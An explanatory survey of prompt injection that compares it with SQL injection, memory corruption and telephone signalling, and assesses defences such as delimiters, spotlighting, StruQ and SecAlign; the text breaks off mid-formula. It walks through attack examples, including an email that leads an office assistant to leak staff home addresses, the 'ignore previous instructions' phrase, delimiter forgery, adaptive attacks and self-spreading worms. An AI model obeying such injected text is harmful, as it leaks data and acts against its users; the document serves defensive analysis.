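# Prompt injection compared with earlier vulnerability classes: which safeguards carry over and which do not

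## What prompt injection is, and what a comparison with an older flaw has to show

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. It succeeds when the model follows an outsider's text as if it were an instruction from the software's developer or user. The name dates from September 2022. In *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, Willison (2025) recounts that he only named a problem Riley Goodside was already discussing in public. He chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an older flaw in which text typed into a web page runs as a database command. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) note in *SoK* that OWASP, which ranks software security risks, has put prompt injection first in every edition of its list for language model applications since 2023.

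The name "prompt injection" invites a comparison with SQL injection, and other comparisons have followed. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes the attack as social engineering, which includes phishing. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), prefers to compare it to the confused deputy, a program with privileges of its own that a less privileged party induces to misuse them. Engineers also compare it to memory corruption, where input overwrites part of a program's memory and can take control of it, and to side channels, where a device leaks secrets through its timing or power use. Each comparison suggests reusing safeguards that worked at least tolerably against the older problem.

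### How text becomes action

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It produces each new token after reading its context, a single sequence of all the tokens it has been given so far from every source. Damianakis and Psounis write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is everything else, including retrieved documents, web pages, tool output and stored memories. The model is supposed to follow s and u and treat d as material to work on.

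Take an office assistant that reads an employee's incoming mail, looks up employee records and can send mail. The employee asks for a summary of the morning's messages. Once the assistant has fetched them, its context looks roughly like this:

| Part of the context | Role label | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and the list of tools | developer | The developer |
| The request for a summary | user | The employee |
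| The call that fetches the mail | assistant | The model |
| The text of the messages | tool | Anyone who has the address |

The last row is untrusted content, meaning any text in the context that someone other than the developer or the user wrote.

The role labels in the middle column are themselves tokens in the sequence. OpenAI describes one such scheme in its guide to "harmony", the format that its gpt-oss models use. A special token opens each message, a short header gives the role, another special token introduces the content, and a third closes the message. The five roles, in descending order of authority, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The system message carries settings such as the current date, and what most people call the system prompt goes in the developer message.

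OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a document on how its models should behave, specifies that the application always sets a message's role label, so an outsider cannot choose it. The application therefore has a coarse record of provenance, meaning which party a piece of text came from. The label "tool" shows that a message arrived through the mail tool, but not whether a colleague or a stranger wrote it. The record is less clear still for the user role, which the Model Spec describes as covering both input from end users and, as a catch-all, data that a developer wants to supply.

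A language model acts through tool calls. The developer's message lists the available functions and the arguments each one takes. To call one, the model outputs the function's name and arguments, followed by a special token that signals the surrounding software to stop generating. That software runs the function, appends the result to the context as a new message with the tool role, and runs the model again on the whole sequence. To send an email, for example, the model produces text that requests it, and ordinary code sends it. A language model connected to tools in this way is called an agent.

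Suppose one of the morning's messages comes from outside the company and concerns arrangements for a training day. It looks routine, but it asks that the reply include the finance team's home addresses so that the organisers can post materials. The model should output a summary next, but instead it outputs a call to look up employee records. The software runs the call because the assistant has permission to look up records. The addresses enter the context, and the model then outputs a call to email them to the organisers. The employee, who asked only for a summary, may well still receive a good one. No password leaked, no program crashed, and the conventional software all did what its developers built it to do.

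Real products have failed in similar ways. Damianakis and Psounis cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without the user clicking on anything. They also cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections. That is about one in a hundred thousand, but this rate doesn't measure the risk of a targeted attack, because someone attacking a particular mailbox doesn't need to wait for its owner to visit the right page.

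### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The training-day message is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker without direct access to the system places text in content that the model reads while working. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave an early systematic account of the indirect form and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chat, among other systems. They observed that the working assumption until then had been that the attacker would be the person typing the prompt. *Generative AI Models* (2024) lists two further points that matter to anyone relying on staff to notice an attack: the text can use characters that the model processes but the screen does not display, and the attack can displace the user's instructions as well as the developer's.

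An indirect injection can do harm even when the model has no tools. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a line telling the model to rate that applicant as the best fit. If the employer relies on the model's recommendations, its written answer alone can distort the hiring decision.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, whom the developer sees as an outsider, and the target is the developer's instructions. Willison's example is a translation service whose one-line prompt asks the model to translate whatever follows into French. A user asks for a pirate poem in Spanish and gets the poem instead of a translation.

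The user is also the attacker in a jailbreak, which is why people confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. A jailbreak tries to get past the model's safety training to obtain content that its makers trained it to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish the two by what the attack overrides. If there are no developer or user instructions to override, the attack is not an injection, however it is worded. For example, getting a dangerous recipe from a model that has no system prompt is only a jailbreak. Persuading a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection, though it breaks no safety rule. An attack can be both if it targets safety rules that a developer has written into the system prompt.

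The term "prompt injection" has no settled usage. In a report on attacks against machine learning, the US standards agency NIST classed jailbreaking as direct prompt injection. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called that a misclassification. A buyer who hears that a product "stops prompt injection" should therefore find out which attack the supplier tested.

### What is supposed to be new

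Writers on the subject think three features set prompt injection apart: the model is itself the interpreter, it cannot receive instructions through a separate channel, and it fails with some probability rather than always or never.

In computing, an interpreter is whatever turns text into behaviour. A database engine accepts commands in a formal grammar, and an engineer can state exactly which strings count as commands, whereas a language model takes commands in English, so any sentence might be one. Willison recorded an example that involved no attacker. Somebody built a question-answering chatbot on the documentation for Willison's software and asked it about the meaning of life, and it replied as a witty gerbil. The search step had retrieved old release notes containing a sample prompt that asked a model to pretend to be a gerbil. The line was harmless as documentation, but the model treated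 it as an instruction.

Developers rely on role labels as a substitute for the missing instruction channel, but the labels only give the model a ranking of whose instructions take priority, which it learns in training. They do not provide instruction/data separation, a boundary enforced by the system that stops material to be processed from being carried out as a command. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives scores for a small model, GPT-5 Mini, before and after extra training on conflicts between roles. The score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 for conflicts between developer and user instructions, but stayed at 0.86 for conflicts between system and developer instructions. OpenAI also reports better resistance to malicious tool output. Training improved the model's behavior by degrees, which would not happen with a boundary enforced by software.

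Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation of why the ranking sometimes fails. They wrapped identical passages of text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which label a passage carried. Since the words were the same every time, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on the activations. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, run on the open model gpt-oss-20b. For passages that the model had written as its own reasoning, the classifier gave an average probability of 85% that they were reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when every label was removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was relabelled as coming from the user. The result depended on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the labels.

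Ye and colleagues also have stronger evidence than one chat about gardening. They sorted 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data by how far the classifier showed the model mistaking the source of the text. The attack succeeded in 2% of cases at the low end and 70% at the high end. That correlation need not be causal, but in a separate experiment they reworded attack texts to keep the argument and remove the imitated style, and success fell from 61% to 10%. This suggests that, in the models they tested, the label is one of several cues to who wrote a text, and that an attacker controls the stronger ones.

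Then there is chance. A model usually samples its output, so the same message can redirect the assistant on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Damianakis and Psounis build this into their definition of the attacker's aim, which is to find the text x that attains

sup over x of Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True]

where R is the model's response once x is in the context, O is the attacker's objective, and JUDGE is a yes-or-no check on whether the response achieves it against the policy in force. The probability is there because the same input can produce different responses. The supremum, roughly the highest value attainable, is there because the attacker chooses the text.

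An attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which an attack achieves its goal, means little unless one knows who chose the attempts. People often confuse the typical attempt with the best one. In the data that Damianakis and Psounis gathered from two public competitions, only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their objective. But Willison reports that in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got through most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of those defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Willison's rule is that a fix that works 99% of the time is no fix, because somebody will find the remaining 1%. That is right when attackers can easily keep trying, but too strict when a success gains them almost nothing.

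Perhaps none of the three features is strictly new. A clerk who opens the post also interprets ordinary language and has no separate channel for orders, and some well-regarded defences against memory corruption work only with some probability. But it is unusual for all three to occur together in a component that holds permissions and works at machine speed.

### Diagnosis and prescription

An organisation chooses which control to buy or write into a contract based on the older flaw it compares prompt injection to. If the comparison is wrong, it will choose a control that cannot protect against prompt injection as well as it protected against the older flaw.

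Comparing prompt injection with an older flaw can involve two claims: that both flaws arise in the same way, and that whatever stopped the older one will stop the newer one. The first can be true even if the second is false. David C disputes both claims in the comparison with SQL injection. He grants that the two flaws look alike at first, but argues that a database processes data and instructions differently while a model does not distinguish between them, so the remedy for SQL injection may never work for prompt injection. A comparison that describes the attack poorly can still point to a useful safeguard, because a rule that limits damage works however the damage began.

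Anyone who wants to require an old safeguard again needs to establish which property of the old system it relied on, whether a language model has that property, and what evidence would show that it does. The evidence needed depends on the kind of property. If software enforces a boundary, an engineer can read the code and argue that no input crosses it. A tendency produced by training can only be measured, and whoever reports the measurement has to state what counted as success, how many attempts the attackers had, and whether they knew which defence they were facing.

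Suppliers may sell jailbreak filters as prompt injection detection. These filters rely on attacks being recognisable from their wording, as with a request for a napalm recipe, which is suspect whoever sends it. Attacks in the office assistant's mail can't be recognised this way, because a request to send out the finance team's home addresses is routine from the head of personnel but an attack from a stranger, and the wording can be identical. Willison warns against buying such filters on similar grounds, because the dangerous request is specific to the application and a filter trained on known jailbreaks won't have been trained on it. A high score on a public collection of jailbreaks doesn't change that verdict, but a trial inside the buyer's own application could, if it mixed attack messages written against the filter with legitimate requests for the same actions.

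## SQL injection: why there is no equivalent of a parameterised query

### How the attack got its name

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted an example that used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The prompt asked for a translation from English into French, but the sentence to translate was an order to ignore those directions and output "Haha pwned!!", and the model did so. A longer prompt, which warned that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model, failed in the same way.

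The next day, Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He had noticed that developers built on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions and a user's text into one string, which is also how careless programmers build SQL queries. He hoped that parameterised queries would carry over, and asked for a way to call the model with the instructions in one parameter and the data in another.

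Others had found the flaw earlier. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) says the company reported it to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and kept the report private until 22 September. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, gives the same order of events and credits the May report to Jon Cefalu. Preamble called the flaw "command injection", according to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* by McHugh (2026), who works there. Both "command injection" and "prompt injection" place the flaw in a class that engineers know how to fix, and Hackaday (2022) described it as another case of user input being mistaken for instructions. But four days after the flaw was named, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection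 reliably.

### What a prepared statement does

Suppose a company keeps its staff directory in a database, and a web form lets people search it by surname. Careless code builds the query by joining strings:

```
query = "SELECT email FROM staff WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
```

The single quotes tell the database where the surname starts and ends. If somebody types `Patel`, the database returns Patel's address. If somebody types `x' OR 'a' = 'a`, the first quote mark in that input closes the surname early, and the database receives this:

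```
SELECT email FROM staff WHERE surname = 'x' OR 'a' = 'a'
```

The query now has a second condition that is true of every row, so the database returns every address in the company. An ordinary search for O'Neill breaks the same code, because the apostrophe ends the surname after the O.

A prepared statement, also known as a parameterised query, sends the database a template first:

```
SELECT email FROM staff WHERE surname = ?
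```

The database's parser, which works out a query's grammatical structure, reads this template before any surname arrives. It determines that the query returns one column from one table and makes one comparison, with an empty slot on the right-hand side. The program then binds the surname to the slot. Because parsing is already finished, the database only compares the attacker's string with the surnames on file and finds no match. Some database drivers get the same result by quoting the value automatically, which relies on the same formal grammar.

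This procedure works without recognising attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that fixing the query's structure beforehand solved SQL injection, whereas better detection of malicious queries did not. The guarantee therefore covers inputs nobody has thought of yet.

A slot in a parameterised query can hold a value, but not a column name or a sort direction, because those are part of the query's structure. SQLServerCentral's *Guarding Against SQL Injection at the Database Layer (SQL Server)* (2026) describes a week spent tracing a hole in a system that had been "fully parameterised" for years. The hole was in an old feature that let users choose how to sort their results. Where outside input has to choose part of the structure, the remedy is an allow-list, with code that accepts a few named columns and refuses anything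 else.

### The injection family

SQL injection has several relatives. In each of them, commands and outside material travel together, and the receiving system confuses the two.

| Flaw | How outside material becomes a command | Usual cure |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A quote mark in a search term ends the value and begins new query text | Prepared statements |
| Cross-site scripting | A search term containing script tags runs as code when a web page displays it | The web framework escapes the characters that open a tag |
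| Shell injection | Special symbols in an argument make the operating system's command shell run a second command | The program passes its arguments as a list, without using a shell |
| Telephone fraud | A caller plays a 2600 Hz tone, which the network uses as a control signal | A separate channel for control signals |

The telephone case is the oldest. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* recounts how John Draper found that a plastic whistle from a cereal box produced the right tone for free calls. AT&T could change its tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but the flaw remained as long as voices and commands shared a channel. Signalling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel, so whistling into the handset no longer worked.

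*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) calls prompt injection "yet another instance of this vulnerability pattern". That description fits the office assistant, because a stranger's email and the employee's request reach the model in one sequence of tokens. It doesn't establish whether the same fixes work there, though people have tried most of them.

### Trying the cures on the office assistant

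Escaping was the first defence proposed. On the day Willison named the attack, Goodside suggested putting the user's text inside a quoted string in JSON, a standard data format, so that the model could tell where the text began and ended. Brian Mastenbrook got past this with text that imitated a finished translation and then gave directions for "the next translation". Escaping works in SQL because the grammar specifies which characters can end a string, and software can neutralise all of them. English has no such characters, so the training-day message contains nothing to escape and would reach the model unchanged.

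Developers can put delimiters, which are marks showing where outside text starts and stops, around that text and instruct the model not to obey anything between them. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) reports tests of this defence on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Without a defence, about 60% of the attack documents succeeded. A warning in the system prompt barely helped, while delimiters cut the rate by about half. The paper still advises against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learns which marks the developer uses can write the closing mark into a document so that the text after it appears to be outside the delimiters.

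Software can block forged delimiters. Chen and colleagues reserve special tokens as delimiters and strip them from incoming data, repeating the pass until none remain, because deleting one can join the text on either side into another. This part of their design guarantees, as a parser can, that no reserved token arrives in the data. But the model also responds to text that resembles a delimiter, whereas a database would reject a misspelt keyword as a syntax error. On an undefended version of Llama-7B, a small open model, a fake reply followed by an exact copy of the delimiters succeeded in 96% of cases, and so did the most effective near-copy, with changes such as a different number of hash marks or a misspelt word.

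Hines and colleagues recommend a more thorough kind of marking called spotlighting, a family of methods meant to make the provenance of outside text visible throughout. In datamarking, the application replaces every space in the email with an unusual character and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. In encoding, it converts the whole email into base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols and which a capable model can read. When GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote summaries, datamarking cut the attack success rate from around half to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo did its ordinary tasks markedly worse on encoded text, though GPT-4 could mostly handle it.

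These are large gains for so little effort, but the test was an easy one. All 1,000 attack documents were variations on one crude demand that the model forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. An attack counted as successful only if it took over the whole reply, so a proper summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. Hines and colleagues say the same trends appear under a looser count, but the training-day message is a different sort of attack because it leaves the summary intact and does its damage through a tool call.

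A developer can also change the marker every time. A marker of k characters drawn from a set of N has Nᵏ possible values, so an attacker has about one chance in 24 million of guessing a random five-character marker drawn from 30 symbols. That figure measures how hard the marker is to forge, not how often the model will disregard correctly marked text. The training-day message needs no forged marker and succeeds if the model acts on marked text even occasionally.

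*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's model, describes a defence that inserted a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. Further experiments indicated that the marking helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger the model. If so, marking should help least against an attack written as ordinary office correspondence, which contains no trigger phrase.

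The last borrowed safeguard is to block known attack phrases. Web application firewalls do this for SQL injection, but CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025) describes them even for that purpose as a band-aid or second line of defence. David C warns against blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" because there are endless ways to reword an attack. That phrase may matter little to attackers anyway. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the undefended Llama model, attacks built on it succeeded only 12% of the time, far less often than those using fake replies. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that attackers can defeat most filters of this kind by using base64, unusual Unicode characters or split words. A screening model that reads the email for meaning is itself open to injection.

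Phrase matching can still be of limited use. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, describes a defence that uses it only to raise a warning. A separate set of fixed rules examines each tool call the model requests and allows it, blocks it or sends it for review. If phrase matching misses a phrase, there is less warning, but these rules still apply.

### The NCSC's case, and what survives of the comparison

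In December 2025, David C argued in a piece for the NCSC that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous as well as inexact. In a database, an instruction is something the engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. The fixes for SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows all enforce a distinction that the system already has. David C argues that training a model to favour instructions, marking the data and detecting attacks are all attempts to impose such a distinction on a technology that only predicts the next token. He therefore doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed.

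The danger is that developers who expect an equivalent of the parameterised query will combine their own instructions with outside text and treat the model's response as though a robust boundary had separated the two. David C's NCSC post draws on the history of SQL injection, which researchers first described in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases and few were protected, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Developers are now adding language models to most kinds of application, and prompt injection may have no complete fix. The post therefore advises designing for residual risk, treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", and leaving it out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. It also recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack.

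Language models have no inherent distinction between data and instructions, but this does not prove that nobody can add one. Computer memory has no such distinction either because, as CERT.at explains, it stores patterns of bits regardless of how the processor will interpret them. Designers later gave operating systems a way to mark regions of memory as non-executable. The NCSC's cautiously worded conclusion depends on whether anyone can do something comparable inside a language model.

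Chen and colleagues propose an interface that takes the developer's prompt and the outside data as two separate inputs, as Willison had wished for in 2022. Separating the inputs is not enough on its own. Niel Thiart pointed out in 2022 that one of OpenAI's models already accepted an instruction and an input separately, and attacks placed in the input still worked. Chen and colleagues therefore also train the model to ignore instructions in the data, and they describe the result as not yet fully secure. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that parameterised prompts were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the models available then.

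Most other writers who still class prompt injection as a form of injection now claim only that it has the same cause. Schneier on Security traces it to the flaw the old telephone network had, mixing data with commands, but adds that nobody can separate the two in a model as engineers did in the network. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* lists the flaw alongside SQL injection and marks its fix as "open". Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, raises a different objection, that even a perfect fix would leave decisions about access to be made. If one agent reads a confidential dataset, a second reads another and a third combines them for a user, somebody still has to decide whether that user may see the combination. This problem arises without an attacker, and prepared statements would not solve it.

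McHugh calls the analogy with SQL injection useful for describing an attack but "a poor guide to mitigation", and uses it to divide attacks into seven components. Five are parts of the text: the innocent-looking carrier, any concealment, the context-break, the privilege escalation and the payload. The other two are the routes by which the text enters and the results leave. Like the stray quote mark in SQL injection, the context-break ends the trusted text so that what follows passes for a new command.

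In the scheme's terms, the carrier of the training-day message is a routine note about a course, the payload is the request for addresses, and the results leave in a reply. The message differs from SQL injection in having no context-break, because the attacker only has to ask for the addresses. In the directory search, the attacker had to close the quotation before doing anything else, and a prepared statement makes that step impossible.

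### When an email may properly give instructions

A customer's name never needs to change a database query, but an employee may well want an email to change what an assistant does. Schneier on Security describes this influence of data on a model's behaviour as "a feature, not a bug", and it is a large part of why people buy assistants.

CERT.at describes a chief executive who received a phishing email and forwarded it to a secretary with the words "please handle this". The executive wanted the secretary to check whether the message was genuine and act accordingly, but the secretary took it to mean "please execute what this mail demands". Both readings are reasonable, and the second would often have been right for a genuine email, such as a supplier's invoice.

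Suppose the employee tells the office assistant to reply to the training-day organisers' email with whatever they need. The email asks how many people will attend and requests the finance team's home addresses. The employee now wants the first request carried out, but almost certainly not the second. Even a perfect record of provenance would give both requests the same label, because the same outsider wrote them in the same email. To tell them apart, the assistant needs to know what the employee meant and what the company permits, and it can't determine either from the text alone.

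Chen and colleagues first require that their system never execute instructions found in the data. That suits a program that rates CVs or translates documents, but taken literally, it would also stop the assistant from answering the organisers' question about numbers. If the employee says "send them the headcount", a defender of the rule could reply that the employee has chosen the action and the email supplies only values, like a surname in a slot. That defence fails if the employee says "please handle this", because the action then depends on the email.

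A model can also follow instructions in a text when no attacker put them there, as happened with the release notes about the gerbil. Hines and colleagues call this "accidental" injection. A newsletter that ends with a request to forward it to the whole team would be enough to cause it. Any rule strict enough to stop every such accident would also block some of the work the employee wanted done.

The SQL precedent for this situation is the allow-list for sort columns, not the prepared statement. With sort columns, outside input has to choose part of the query's structure, and the developer decides in advance which choices exist. CERT.at suggests something similar for assistants, where an email might lead the model to propose a calendar entry but not to delete appointments. Such an allow-list would not establish what the employee meant, but it would limit the harm from a wrong guess.

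### What a successful attack can do

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the comparison with SQL injection leads people to underestimate the damage prompt injection can do. They compare prompt injection with SQL, script and shell injection on ten points, from the language of the attack to its outcome. In their account, SQL injection typically corrupts or steals the contents of a database. Prompt injection can affect anything the application has permission to access, and researchers have used it to steal data, spy on users through video and spread from one system to another. Brodt and colleagues call such attacks "promptware" and argue that they behave like malware.

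They divide an attack into seven stages: getting the text into the context, overcoming the model's refusals, finding out what the model can access, persisting, taking further orders from the attacker, spreading, and achieving the final aim. In the office assistant, a message that got a line saved to long-term memory could keep affecting the assistant after the employee deleted the message. If it also made the assistant send copies of the message to colleagues, it would be a worm. A defence that only inspects incoming mail can't stop either once one message gets through.

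The evidence shows that such attacks are possible but gives little indication of how common they are. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 prominent studies and incidents, a selection likely to favour elaborate attacks. They put the number of attacks that pass through four or more stages at no fewer than 21 in their abstract, but at no fewer than 15 in their introduction. In *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, Coker (2026) reported in August that incidents remain limited, even though the flaw is still at the top of OWASP's list. The contrast with SQL injection is also less sharp than Brodt and colleagues suggest, since David C notes that an SQL attack can let an intruder run code as the database server. For either flaw, the damage depends heavily on what the compromised component has permission to do.

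### Claims that an assessor should not credit

An assessor should not credit a supplier's claim that its product stops prompt injection by sanitising all input. Removing special characters or known phrases leaves the training-day message unchanged, while removing everything that looks like a request prevents the assistant from telling the employee what the organisers asked for. David C advises being wary of any product said to "stop" prompt injection and preferring suppliers who understand how theirs reduces it.

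A supplier who claims to keep instructions and data separate should have to say where the separation ends. If the application stores them in different fields but then writes both into one context, it can track their provenance only until they are combined, and no boundary is enforced after that. The term "parameterised prompts" implies the same protection as prepared statements, so a supplier who uses it should have to name the component that does the parser's job. If that component is the model, the separation depends on a trained tendency, and only measurement can support the claim. Judged that way, spotlighting deserves credit as a low-effort way to make attacks fail more often.

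The tools behind the assistant still need real prepared statements. McHugh describes an authorised test in which an injected message caused a customer-service agent to pass a piece of SQL as a customer number, using the same always-true condition as the directory search above. A detector that checks only the chat, or only the SQL, would miss half of that attack. If the office assistant looks up employee records in a database, its developers should treat every argument the model produces as outside input and bind it to a slot, as they would with text typed into a web form.

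## Memory corruption: whether a boundary can be built into the model

Language models don't enforce a distinction between instructions and data, and most computers once didn't either. Engineers added this distinction to computer memory after years of attacks, and several research groups are now trying to add it to language models.

### How an overflow takes control

Suppose an old mail program, written in the language C, copies each sender's name into a space of 64 bytes. The space lies on the stack, an area of memory that holds a function's working data. Close by is the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the function finishes. On a typical 64-bit machine the layout might be as follows:

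| Bytes | Intended contents | Contents after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | The sender's name | The attacker's machine code |
| 64–71 | A value saved for the calling function | Filler |
| 72–79 | The return address | The address of byte 0 |

C does not check that the name fits in the space reserved for it. If an attacker sends 80 bytes as the name, the copy runs past the end of that space and overwrites the return address. When the function finishes, the processor follows the new return address to byte 0, the start of the name, and runs the name as a program with all the mail program's permissions.

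### What stopped it, and what each defence relied on

Operating systems divide memory into pages and record each page's permissions. Non-executable memory adds a permission bit that the processor checks whenever it fetches an instruction. If the stack's pages are marked non-executable, the processor halts the program instead of running the attacker's code. The program can still read and display the name, because reading a byte and executing it are separate operations. CERT.at points out that the PDP-11/45, a minicomputer of the 1970s, already kept instructions and data in separate spaces. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) dates AMD's version of the bit to 2003 and widespread operating system support to 2004.

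Attackers responded by reusing code already in memory. In a return-to-libc attack, the overlong name replaces the return address with the address of an existing library function, such as one that runs shell commands. In return-oriented programming, the attacker fills the stack with a list of addresses, each pointing to a few existing instructions that end in a return. Each return sends the processor to the next address on the list, so the fragments run in sequence and together do what the attacker wants. Non-executable memory works as designed but stops neither attack, because every instruction comes from a page that is allowed to run.

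Control-flow integrity restricts where a program may jump. The compiler works out the legitimate destinations from the source code and inserts checks that stop the program before it jumps anywhere else, such as into the middle of a library function. The protection depends on how restrictive the list of destinations is, because an attacker can still chain jumps that the list permits.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and Java prevent buffer overflows. They track each buffer's size, so copying 80 bytes into a 64-byte buffer fails before anything is overwritten. Other defences, such as loading code at random addresses, only make an attack less likely to succeed.

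Non-executable memory relied on hardware that can mark a page and block code on it from running. Control-flow integrity and memory-safe languages relied on a specification of what the program should do. The source code largely supplies that specification, such as where a function should return or that a buffer holds 64 bytes. Protecting a language model in the same way therefore requires a similar enforcement mechanism or a specification of what the model should do, and preferably both.

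### The proposed parallel

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In a standard model, the word "send" has the same embedding in the developer's instructions as in a stranger's email. Pant and colleagues compare this shared embedding space to shared memory, and set out a row of further counterparts:

| Conventional computer | Language model |
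|---|---|
| Program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction | Attention, which determines how much each earlier token counts |
| Buffer overflow | Prompt injection |
| Non-executable bit | Separation built into the architecture (proposed) |
| Memory-safe languages | No counterpart yet |

The comparison with memory corruption is an explanation, not part of the formal proof. The proposed equivalent of the non-executable bit is a typed input channel, in which the application marks each token as instruction or data and an outsider cannot change the mark.

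The program counter has the weakest counterpart in a language model. A processor fetches one instruction at a time from one address, and hardware can check that address. Attention computes a weighted average over all the earlier tokens, and the model uses the result both to interpret an email and to choose its next action. The model therefore has no separate execution step at which a check could block an instruction.

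Even a perfect typed channel would allow attacks that resemble code reuse. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that hostile data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction. Suppose the employee tells the office assistant to send the headcount to the training-day organisers, and the attacker's email gives a false contact address. The assistant uses a permitted tool to do what the employee asked, but the headcount goes to the attacker.

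### Measuring separation

Anyone who claims to have built a boundary needs a way to demonstrate it. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, define separation by treating a model g as a function of two inputs, a task s and some data d. They add a short request x, called the probe, to one input or the other and compare the replies:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

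Here D measures how far apart two distributions of replies are, and E is the average over many examples. A model that joined its two inputs would score zero, because moving the probe would change nothing.

Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues test for tell-tale words. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the reply contains the word "murder", the model has answered the probe. The separation score is the share of probes answered in the instructions that the model ignores when they are in the data. If a model answers 80 of 100 probes in the instructions, and 60 of those 80 in the data, its separation score is 20/80, or 25%. Its utility score is 80%, the share of all probes it answers in the instructions, which guards against a model that ignores probes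 because it can't answer them.

Without special measures, nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13.3% and 73.2% on 9,160 examples. More capable models in a family tended to do worse, perhaps because weaker ones could not manage two tasks at once. A carefully chosen prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had also helped to generate the test. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) raised the average score of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%. But it also made them worse at following requests in the place where they should follow them, and their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

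Those scores are now of historical interest, but the method remains useful because it measures separation and utility together. It is weak as a security test because it averages over harmless questions that nobody has tuned to succeed. A model that scores 95% still answers about one in twenty of these questions when they appear in the data, and a real attacker would look for wording that works more often.

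### Training the model to respect the label

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of roles that a model learns in training. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* collects later results for this and other trained defences. On a scale where 1 means complete success, existing attacks that had not been tuned to the hierarchy scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks against GPT-4o-mini.

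StruQ, Chen and colleagues' design with two inputs, adds training examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct reply ignores it. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that StruQ requires retraining and a modified interface. A company that rents a closed model through a supplier's interface may be unable to arrange either.

SecAlign, a successor to StruQ from the same research group, trains on pairs of replies to the same attacked input. One reply does the user's task and the other obeys the attacker, and training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. StruQ and SecAlign both originally reported near-zero attack success, but against fixed attacks. A later team used GCG, which alters an attack token by token, guided by the model's own gradients, until the attacker's preferred output becomes likely. On one benchmark, the attack's success rate was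 about 100% against StruQ and 88% against SecAlign. On another, it was between 80% and 100% against StruQ and 46% against SecAlign. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes an attack that exploits the architecture of such models and works much better than GCG. *Adaptive Evaluation* reports that this attack had success rates of up to 85–95% against StruQ, SecAlign and a successor on prompts the attacker had not seen.

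Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, blame the way these methods grade a reply. A model can write a perfectly good summary and then obey the attacker in its last sentence, and a single grade for the whole reply does not identify which words were wrong. SecOPD grades every token. During training, the model replies to an input that contains an attack, while a frozen copy of the original model receives the same input with the attack removed. The grade for token zₜ is

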